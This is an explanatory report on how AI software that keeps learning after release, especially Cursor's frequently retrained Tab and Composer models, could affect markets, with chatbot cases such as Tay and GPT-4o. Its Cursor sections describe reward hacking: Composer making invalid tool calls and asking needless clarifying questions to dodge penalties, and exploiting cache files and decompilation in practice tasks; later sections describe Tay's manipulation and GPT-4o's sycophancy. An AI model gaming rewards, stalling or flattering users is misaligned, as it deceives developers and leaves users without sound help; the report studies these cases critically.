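# How fast AI software that keeps learning could change markets and institutions

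## What it means for software to keep learning after release

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system that comes from its use after release. Social media feeds have worked this way for years, using clicks on today's posts to adjust what they show later. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly do not. Their developers stop training them before release, so a user's complaint does not change the model. Some developers have begun to allow some learning after release. Software that changes within hours might affect prices, jobs or public risks faster than firms and regulators can respond, but whether it does so has to be measured.

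### How developers make and replace a language model

A language model is a neural network, and the numbers inside it, called weights, determine what it does. The weights start out random. The developer trains the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights so that it predicts each next word a little better. More training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Along the way the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, then picks one, tests it and releases it.

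After release, the weights stay fixed, and the result is a frozen model. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Everyone gets the same model until the next version replaces it, usually some months later. The explainer describes that replacement as retraining on everything the old model learned plus the new material. This slightly overstates what is needed, since a developer can also continue from an existing checkpoint and mix in older data. Either way, the developer updates the model in large batches and tests it before release.

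Frozen software can still change over the years as new versions replace old ones. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) note in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed language models, that behaviour can drift between successive releases even while average ability improves. A customer who has checked one version can find that the next no longer behaves as it did in the check.

### Ways a system can change in use

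Suppose a programmer is building a booking system with a coding assistant, and the assistant writes a function that saves appointments in local time. The programmer points out that the project keeps all times in UTC, the universal time standard, so the assistant rewrites the function. How much of that correction remains a week later depends on where it was stored.

| Where the correction goes | What remains | Who receives it |
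|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | Nothing after the session | The programmer, that day |
| A stored memory | A note such as "prefers UTC", loaded into later sessions | The programmer |
| An instruction or skill file in the project | A written rule that anyone on the team can read or delete | Every colleague who opens the project with the assistant |
| The surrounding program or its tools | An automatic check that rejects local times | Everyone who runs that version of the program |
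| The weights | A slight rise in the odds of writing UTC, with no line of text to point to | Every user of the model |

An instruction file is text that the assistant loads at the start of each session. A skill file holds instructions for one kind of job, and the assistant opens it when such a job comes up. Changes to either file are easy to undo, but changes to the model's weights are harder to reverse. A single correction changes the weights very little, so a developer collects many sessions, turns them into scores and trains the model on all of them. The resulting changes also affect people with other projects, some of whom want something different, such as times shown in local time. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is an intermediate option in which a developer trains a small extra layer of weights on top of a frozen model. That layer can serve one customer or one task.

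Every row of the table after the first counts as continual learning in the broad sense, but people use the term differently and often talk past each other. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reserves the term for changes to a model's weights that come from deployment. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) sorts methods by when, where and how the change happens. So two people can both be right when one says that models still cannot learn and the other says that an assistant remembers last month's work.

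Developers have good reason to keep several ways for software to learn after release. Abbas and colleagues observe that a deployed assistant should remember a preference tomorrow, reflect a changed policy next week and still have the abilities validated last month. They argue that changing the model's weights is the wrong way to meet some of these requirements.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A database can store a new record without changing the old ones, but a neural network learns by adjusting weights that each contribute to many abilities. When it trains on a new task, the adjustments take into account only the errors on that task, not any damage to older abilities. A model trained hard on a month of booking software may get worse at chemistry, even though none of the examples mentioned chemistry. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, they first saw it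 in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, it persists in modern language models, and some evidence suggests that it is worse in larger ones.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies for forgetting into three families. With replay, the developer trains the model on old data, or regenerated versions of it, alongside the new. Regularisation limits changes to important weights. The best-known method, DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation of 2017, slows changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The third family adds new capacity for each new skill. Networks can also have the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, in which long training on one thing leaves them nearly unable to learn the next.

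Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and credits the ideas behind an algorithm named continual backprop. He has a stake in the answer because he just co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously. Only a demonstration on a large commercial model would settle the question.

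Even if the technical obstacles to continued learning were solved, providers might still keep their models fixed after release. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, says that customers' trust depends on static weights because they expect what worked yesterday to work today. Malicious users could deliberately train a model to behave badly, and tests done before release would no longer reflect how the product behaves in use. Giving each user a separate full set of weights would also raise costs, because the provider could no longer process many users' requests together as it can with one shared set.

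### When notes suffice and when the weights must change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a July study by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, directly tested the choice between keeping notes and updating a model's weights. It defines continual learning as growing more competent while the world changes, and it separates change across space (a new kind of task) from change over time (the same task, but with different facts or circumstances). It uses this distinction to derive four settings: unrelated tasks in sequence, facts that get revised, slow drift in noisy data, and a web application whose state changes because of the agent's own actions.

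The researchers ran eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. Two leave the weights unchanged. GEPA improves a prompt by repeatedly criticising and mutating it, and ACE edits a playbook of notes. Four methods change all the weights. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains on correct answers, and SDFT adds a pull towards the outputs of the model's own previous version. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares groups of attempts, and SDPO trains on preferences among the model's own outputs. The last two, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compress context into small add-ons or temporary weight changes.

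All of them use the same scoring. Let R(i, j) be accuracy on stage j after the system has learned stages 1 to i, with K stages in all. Backward transfer is the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over the stages before the last, and a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the average of R(k−1, k) − R(0, k), the gain on a stage from learning the stages before it.

In the sequence of unrelated tasks (tool use, financial questions, biology), GEPA raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40% and then lost nearly all of that gain once the biology stage began. This forgetting occurred even though the weights never changed, because the optimiser kept rewriting the same text for whichever task was current. SDFT learned more slowly but was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

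The ranking reversed on revised facts. The experiment used four snapshots of Wikipedia taken between November 2025 and February 2026, training on facts that had changed and testing on both those and facts that had not. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, scored highest on the changed facts, with an F1 (a zero-to-one measure of overlap with the right answer) of 0.18 on the first batch and 0.24 on the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, because its pull towards its own past corrupted them. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, had the largest single gain of any weight-changing method, 6.2 points, without that trade-off. The abstract's conclusion that online reinforcement learning adapts best to new knowledge therefore holds only if losses on unchanged facts are counted.

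The test of slow drift was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days, year by year from 2015 to 2020. Prompt methods and GRPO got worse on future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from about 50% to about 62%, but that average covers fewer years as the sequence progresses, so the final figure is less reliable than it looks.

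The fourth setting is closest to ordinary use. An agent carried out chains of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying the renamed label to a message. An ACE playbook raised a larger, 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the small model's rate on chains of the same length from zero to 40.0%, but the training examples came from a stronger teacher model, so this is closer to copying an expert than to learning on the job. Success rates fell towards zero in every configuration by ten steps.

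These results suggest a rough, tentative rule. Notes are enough when the lesson fits in a sentence and the model already has the underlying ability, as with the UTC rule. The weights have to change when the lesson is a faint regularity spread over many examples, or a skill the model lacks. Apart from the one test with the larger model, all the evidence comes from a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and an F1 of 0.24 is far below what a product would need.

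If text and weights fail in different ways, one might use both. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Fast-Slow Training, in which the prompt is the fast part and the weights are the slow part. The model draws an answer y to a question x from π_θ(y | x, φ), where θ stands for the weights and φ for the text, and training looks for the θ and φ that together give the highest expected reward. Each cycle begins with the weights held fixed while GEPA tries prompts and a separate frozen model criticises the attempts. GEPA keeps four or eight prompts, each good at different problems. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights six times, with attempts spread evenly over those prompts, and the cycle restarts.

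The combination of new weights and new prompts matched the best result of reinforcement learning alone in a third of the steps on code prediction and fact-checking, and in 1.4 times fewer steps on mathematics. The weights also changed less, and at equal reward the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its output probabilities have shifted, was up to 70% lower. When the task changed every 200 steps, reinforcement learning alone stalled at 21.1% on the second task, while the combination reached 39.8%. The source of the gain depended on the task. On fact-checking, new weights alone gave 11.6%, new prompts alone 10.6% and both together 21.2%, while on mathematics nearly all the gain came from the weights.

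This is the best evidence so far that the two routes help each other. But it comes from laboratory training runs in which most of the tasks are scored automatically, and a programmer's complaint about time zones doesn't come with a score.

### What the large laboratories' products retain

By late 2026 the big laboratories' products learn in use mainly through text and tools. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on 6 November, describes how its Claude models keep notes and revise them by "dreaming", in which the system uses idle time to reread its logs, correct mistakes and reorganise its notes. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on the post, adds that the weights do not change and describes a test with the game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and earned one badge, while the newer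 Fable 5 kept nine files and earned four. Fable 5 is a better model in general, so tidier notes cannot explain all of its extra badges. Clearer evidence comes from a wrong note about a building's position, which sent Claude round in circles until a dreaming pass checked the note against the logs and fixed it.

OpenAI's changes of 25 August 2026 belong in the tools row of the table because they let the product do more without needing new weights. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* lists scheduled tasks that start when an email arrives and a browser that can work on signed-in websites. Google's commercial platform already let customers fit LoRA adapters to its Gemini models early in the year, according to Transformer. Google's more ambitious research design, Hope, had at most 1.3 billion weights. Whole models still arrive as numbered versions, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which appears in the headline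 of the newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. The clearest exception is Cursor, a coding tool whose maker retrains its model on users' sessions every few hours.

Frozen weights may be enough. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* lays out the optimists' case that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model could be given six months of experience in its context window, the text it can work with at once. The Gmail chains are weak evidence against this, since success fell as the record of earlier steps grew, but those models were small and larger ones may do far better.

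### Update interval, effect lag and response lag

"Fast" can refer to three different lengths of time. The update interval is the time between changes to the software in use. The effect lag is the time from a change in the software to a measurable change in users, prices or organisations. The response lag is the time from a harmful or important effect to corrective action by the developer, a court or a regulator.

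A developer can shorten the update interval with more computing power and better engineering, but the effect lag depends on other people. Suppose an update makes the booking assistant slightly worse at handling time zones. Customers can miss appointments as a result only after a programmer accepts the code, the firm releases it and someone makes a booking across time zones. Similarly, a company that could now manage with fewer testers may not reduce their number right away, because its contracts, budgets and routines follow a quarterly schedule.

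Small changes in quality also take many cases to detect. If the share of faulty functions rises from 10% to 11%, telling the two rates apart reliably takes about 15,000 cases from each version, by a standard rule of thumb. A service that handles a million cases a day collects that many within half an hour, but a firm that handles a thousand a day needs two weeks per version. If the firm's software changes every six hours, no version stays in service long enough to collect them.

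The response lag includes steps that faster training does not speed up. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the software, and have the authority to act. If the effect takes two weeks to show and the response takes another week, software that updates every six hours will have changed 84 times by then, and the investigator has to work out which change caused the harm. Restoring an old checkpoint may take minutes once somebody knows which one to restore.

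Infrequent updates can still have fast effects. A frozen model replaced twice a year can change the work of millions of people on the day of the switch.

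## A coding assistant retrained every few hours

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, while its Composer agent takes a request in plain words, then reads files, runs commands and rewrites code over many steps. Cursor has retrained both on users' reactions and deployed new weights several times a day. Its unusually detailed accounts of this process give some idea of how much frequent updates improve a language model.

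### Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each time, it either shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key, or shows nothing. Showing nothing is often the right choice, because half a line of code may not reveal what comes next and a wrong guess breaks the programmer's concentration.

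GitHub's rival product, Copilot, handled this in 2022 with a filter (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). A small separate model used 11 features to score each situation, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

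In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows a suggestion above that threshold and nothing below it. More generally, if the reward for acceptance is a and the penalty for rejection is b, the threshold is b/(a + b), so Cursor can make Tab show more or fewer suggestions by changing two numbers. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of jumps to other places in the code.

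Nobody has to tell the model what p is. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which works from the rewards alone:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the programmer's code, a for what Tab does there, π for the probability the model gives that action, R for the reward and J for the average reward. The left side is the direction to move the weights to raise J. The right side is an average over logged examples, each of which raises or lowers the probability of the action taken, in proportion to the reward it earned.

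Suppose Tab shows a suggestion in 1,000 similar situations and programmers accept 40% of them. The 400 acceptances produce a total upward push of 300 and the 600 rejections a downward push of 150, so Tab becomes more likely to show suggestions of that kind. If programmers accept only 10%, the upward push is 75 and the downward push is 225, and Tab gradually stops showing them.

### Why the data must come from the current model

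The average in that formula covers the actions of the model being trained. Once an update changes the weights, the existing log contains an older model's actions. Suppose the new version offers to complete a whole function where the old one offered a single line. The log holds thousands of programmers' reactions to the single line and hardly any to the function, so the only good way to learn whether programmers want the function is to show it to them. A developer can reweight old data to account for the difference, but the estimate gets noisier as the two versions diverge.

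Cursor releases so often mostly because its training method needs data from the current model, which researchers call "on-policy" data. When Jain wrote, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, or 25 to 33 million requests at Tab's volume. The frequent releases therefore don't mean that the product gets noticeably better every two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions per opportunity hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. The model mainly got better at withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That helps programmers concentrate, and a cruder filter would probably have removed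 some good suggestions too. Jain doesn't say how many updates the improvement took.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a much larger model with a much harder job. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours.

1. Programmers work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they react. A programmer who tells Composer to store times in UTC, after it has used local time, supplies one such reaction. Each cycle collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.
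2. Cursor's software turns the reactions into rewards, for instance according to whether the programmer kept an edit.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant regressions, which would include catastrophic forgetting. One suite is CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers' sessions.
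5. If the results are good, Cursor puts the checkpoint into service and the cycle restarts.

The offline tests in step four miss some regressions, so Cursor supplements CursorBench with controlled comparisons on live traffic. This means some programmers encounter faults before the company has found them.

Most of Composer's training happens in simulated coding sessions, where each step is much faster than a cycle of live training. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model for Cursor during these sessions, says one step of simulated training takes five to fifteen minutes. Between 20 and 60 such steps fit into one live cycle. In simulation, the model can also attempt the same request 16 or even 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows which were better than usual. With a real programmer it gets only one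 attempt, so a bad score may mean only that the task was hard. Cursor needs very large batches to average out that noise.

Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, calls live training "pretty inefficient" in the same podcast, since many processors sit idle during each cycle. Dzhulgakov calls it the "cherry on top". It cannot build a model from nothing, because programmers will not use a bad model and so will not supply feedback.

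The interval may even get longer. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before a programmer looks at the result. Cassano says his team is shortening the cycle for now but will have to lengthen it again as tasks grow. More capable agents could therefore be updated less often, with better evidence for each update.

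### The published gains

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The test ran behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

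Cursor does not state the sample size, margin of error, test length, number of updates or starting levels behind these figures. If the changes are relative, a starting rate of 80 edits kept per 100 would rise to nearly 82, and a starting rate of 10 complaints per 100 replies would fall to 9.7. Programmers are unlikely to notice either difference in a day's work, though the differences add up across a large user base.

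The largest change is in waiting time, which makes the other two harder to interpret. People may complain less because answers arrive sooner, even if the code is no better. An edit that stays in the code may also be wrong. The time-zone fault in the booking system, for example, would be found long after Composer was rewarded for the edit.

### Reward hacking in live training

Live training also made Composer worse in two ways that its reward did not penalise. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

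One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On a task Composer was likely to fail, an ordinary attempt risked a penalty, while an invalid call was left out of the data and drew no penalty. Each penalty made ordinary attempts at such tasks less likely and so made invalid calls more likely, even though they never earned a reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data and scoring them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem.

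The other problem was harder to recognise because it looked like polite behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so a reply without an edit could not lose points for bad code. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit would have been risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask some questions, since requests are often ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, nothing discouraged it from asking too many. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if staff had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

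Composer's reward calculation is similar to Tab's. If doing nothing scores zero, it scores better than any action with a negative expected reward. Cursor wanted Tab to make no suggestion in such cases, but doing nothing doesn't help a programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users object, so every attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. The argument has some merit, but they say it holds only if the reward captures what users want. In both of their examples it did not, and training kept reinforcing the wrong behaviour until Cursor's staff rewrote the scoring. In the case of the questions, the fix depended on people watching a chart of the edit rate, so a hack that didn't show up on any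 chart could last much longer.

Simulated training has the same weakness. Cursor's May 2026 announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, describes practice tasks in which Composer had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one, it worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these cases with AI-based monitoring tools. These hacks happened in practice sessions, but in live training paying customers received the broken calls and unnecessary questions.

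### What 1,750 updates a year could add up to

A coding assistant retrained every five hours could be updated at most about 1,750 times a year. If every update improved the model by 0.1% and the gains compounded, the model would be about 5.75 times better after a year (1.001^1,750). Calculations like this, in which improvements too small for anyone to notice compound into a large one, make continual learning sound explosive.

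The published gains do not show whether anything like this is happening, because the number of updates that produced them is unknown. Cursor released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026 and Composer 2 on 19 March, 38 days later, so there was time for at most 182 five-hour cycles. The 2.28% rise in edits that stay in the code could have come from all 182 or from far fewer.

| Updates behind the 2.28% | Time they would take | Gain per update | Gain after a year at the same rate |
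|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 5 days | 0.098% | 5.6 times |
| 60 | 12.5 days | 0.038% | 1.9 times |
| 182 | 38 days | 0.012% | 1.2 times |

The top row cannot hold for a year in any case. A share of edits cannot exceed 100%, so if 80% of edits stay today, that measure can improve by at most a quarter. The model might keep improving in ways the measure misses, such as handling harder requests, but somebody would have to measure that rather than infer it from the compounding calculation.

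Each update will probably also add less than the one before. Cassano describes reinforcement learning as improving quickly at first, then needing a lot of computing power for further gains over a long period. Some updates only repair earlier ones. When Cursor changed its reward to stop the flood of clarifying questions, the next checkpoints had to recover from the earlier decline, and they still count towards the 1,750. Programmers' projects and habits change too, so part of the training may go into keeping up with them.

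Cursor also could not easily check that every step is an improvement. If 80% of edits stay, confirming a rise of 0.1%, to 80.08%, takes about four million edits from each version, by the same rule of thumb that gave 15,000 cases for the faulty functions. A release test for significant regressions will let through a version that is very slightly worse, and could do so many times in a row. Comparing the latest checkpoint with one from a month earlier would reveal such a decline, but someone has to keep the old checkpoint and run the comparison.

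### The larger steps between named versions

Composer's big improvements have come with its named versions, which Cursor releases every few months, as other developers do. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual uses problems from public software projects in several programming languages.

| Version | Release | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
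|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | October 2025 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 56.9 |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |

Cursor made Composer 1.5 by applying 20 times more reinforcement learning to the same starting model, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). In *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), the company credits the next version's improvement to its first run of continued pretraining, in which a finished model goes back to predicting the next word on a large new body of text, in this case mostly code. A long course of simulated reinforcement learning followed. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Kimi K2.5's score on CursorBench before any of this training as 36.0.

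CursorBench points and the share of edits kept are different units, so nobody can say exactly how many live updates equal one named version. Still, a gain of 17 CursorBench points in one release is a much larger change than two more edits kept in every hundred. Scores also rose on the two public benchmarks, which makes it less likely that Cursor merely tuned the model to its own test.

Switching to a new starting model also interrupts the compounding. Composer 2 began from Kimi K2.5's weights, so any changes live training had made to Composer 1.5's weights did not carry over directly. Cursor could keep the repaired reward functions and the data, which may be worth more than the weights. But a gain that starts over with each named version can compound for a few months at most.

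### Independent checks and other firms

All the figures for live training, including those for Tab, come from Cursor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also publishes CursorBench scores, but it takes them from Cursor's public leaderboard, so they are not an independent measurement.

A later version, Composer 2.5, has been tested independently. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that it scored 63 on a coding index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 65, each in its maker's own coding tool and at a high reasoning setting. Composer is therefore a strong model by a measure that Cursor does not control. The score does not show how much live training contributed, as opposed to pretraining, simulated practice and the surrounding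 program.

Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench, compared with 61.3% for Composer 2. Digital Applied (2026) identifies the test used at Composer 2.5's launch as version 3.1 of the benchmark. Cursor makes the tasks harder over time, so the two-point difference is weak evidence of how much the model improved.

An outsider who wanted to isolate the effect of live training would have to give the same tasks to the same named version every day for some weeks, or obtain two of its checkpoints and compare them. Ordinary benchmarking does neither, and two people who test "Composer 1.5" a week apart may be testing different weights.

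Other firms seem to have been slow to copy the method. In September 2025 Jain called Cursor's approach unusual and said that most other providers used fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. Dzhulgakov thinks that every company with an AI application should train a model on its own product. He says that Fireworks, which sells this service, helps many customers with reinforcement learning, but most of the training he describes happens before release. The method also needs very heavy traffic, user reactions within the hour, and a fairly clear sign of whether the output was good. Cursor has all three, because its many users quickly accept or delete the code it suggests. The developer of a contract-drafting tool might wait months to find out whether a clause was any good.

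Cursor has since put much of its effort into bigger models. When it announced Composer 2.5, the company said it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using ten times more total computing power. In July, SpaceXAI released the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

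### Cursor's three times

The update interval was 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab and about five hours, at the fastest, for Composer.

Only an upper limit on the effect lag is known. Cursor published the A/B results 45 days after it released Composer 1.5, so users' behaviour changed measurably within that time, possibly within a few days. The results measure how programmers treat individual edits and replies, not whether they finish more software.

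Cursor gives no dates for either reward hack, so it is unknown how long each one lasted before a fix reached users. Once staff have corrected a reward, the correction takes about one more cycle, or five hours, to reach users through new weights. Most of the delay was probably the time before anyone noticed the broken tool calls and needless questions.

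## Chatbots whose behaviour changed within days

Cursor's published gains were too small for a programmer to notice in a day's work, but chatbot users have sometimes noticed a change within hours. In some cases the developer had retrained the model, and in others it had changed only the model's instructions or the program around it, which can alter behaviour just as much.

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and modelled on a good-natured young American. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

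It is unclear how much of the change in Tay's behaviour came from learning. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) explains that anyone could tweet "repeat after me" and Tay would post the text that came with it. This trick works without any lasting change in the software. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay also went on to produce offensive posts of its own, which may show that it had learned something from its users.

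### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT enthusiasts were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 model had got worse, though OpenAI denied degrading it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two versions of GPT-4 and two of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI still offered developers both the March and the June version of each model, so the researchers could put the same questions to both. They also turned down the setting that makes answers vary at random. These are some of their results for GPT-4:

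| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions it should refuse | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Answers multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answers US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

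GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. On prime numbers it rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, and on the Wikipedia questions it got worse.

Average scores also understate how much the answers changed. GPT-4's medical score fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers were different, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Random variation explains little of this kind of change. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of the opinion questions in June, whereas running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

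### Two very different results for prime numbers

The first draft by Chen and colleagues reported a much larger fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4%. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100% by calling every number prime, or zero by calling every number composite (not prime), without doing any arithmetic.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, pointed out the flaw and reported a test on 500 composite numbers as well. The March version called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. In the revised study, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own. The June version called almost 99% of the 1,000 numbers composite, so it got nearly all of the composites right and nearly all of the primes wrong, for an overall accuracy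 of 51%.

The March version's 84% is also weak evidence that it was doing arithmetic. The researchers drew their composite numbers at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the whole test. The newsletter ruled out such shortcuts by leaving out numbers with a factor below 30, and it judged all four versions equally bad. But Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March version's answers by hand and found the reasoning mostly sound, so that version may have done some real checking.

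The June version of GPT-4 had clearly stopped following the instruction to think step by step, which the researchers gave to both versions. In March the instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, and replies averaged 638 characters. In June it made almost no difference, and replies averaged four characters, enough for a yes or no.

AI as Normal Technology's main objection was that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities mostly from the long first stage of training, which developers seldom repeat, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning affects which of those abilities it shows. The coding test supports this. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which chat windows use to display code neatly, and the automatic judge rejected code with these marks. With the marks removed, June's code passed on 35 of the 50 problems,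 compared with 26 for March.

The objection is right about what the study shows. But as the newsletter also points out, a change in behaviour can still cause problems for a firm whose software passes GPT-4's code straight to another program, because that software fails until somebody finds the cause. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. To tell lost ability from changed behaviour, a tester has to try several prompts, and few customers do that every time a model changes.

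### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively flattering. The company published two accounts within about a week. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, explains the training and testing in more detail.

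For each update, OpenAI combines many small adjustments that it has tested separately. This one included changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small example shows how harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose the total reward for a reply is (1 − w)q + wu, where q is the main score, u is how much users like the reply, and w is the weight on users' approval. An honest critique of a business plan has q = 0.9 and u = 0.5, and a flattering reply has q = 0.6 and u = 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI gives no weights in its accounts.)

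| Weight on approval, w | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Two changes that each add 0.25 to w would pass if tested separately, because the honest reply would still earn the higher reward, but together they make flattery earn more. This is the same general kind of reward hacking as Composer's needless questions, except that here many users liked the result.

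### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI checked the update with automated tests, hands-on trials by its own experts, and an A/B test on a small number of users. The automated test results looked good, but none of the automated tests used to approve releases measured flattery, even though flattery was against the company's published rules for its models. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

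The A/B test favoured the update. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But OpenAI judges its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had just trained the model on those ratings, so the model was likely to do well in the test because it had learned to please users.

The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025), suggested another reason. Users probably prefer a flattering answer when they compare two replies side by side, but constant flattery puts them off. If so, a short test would have missed the problem even with more users.

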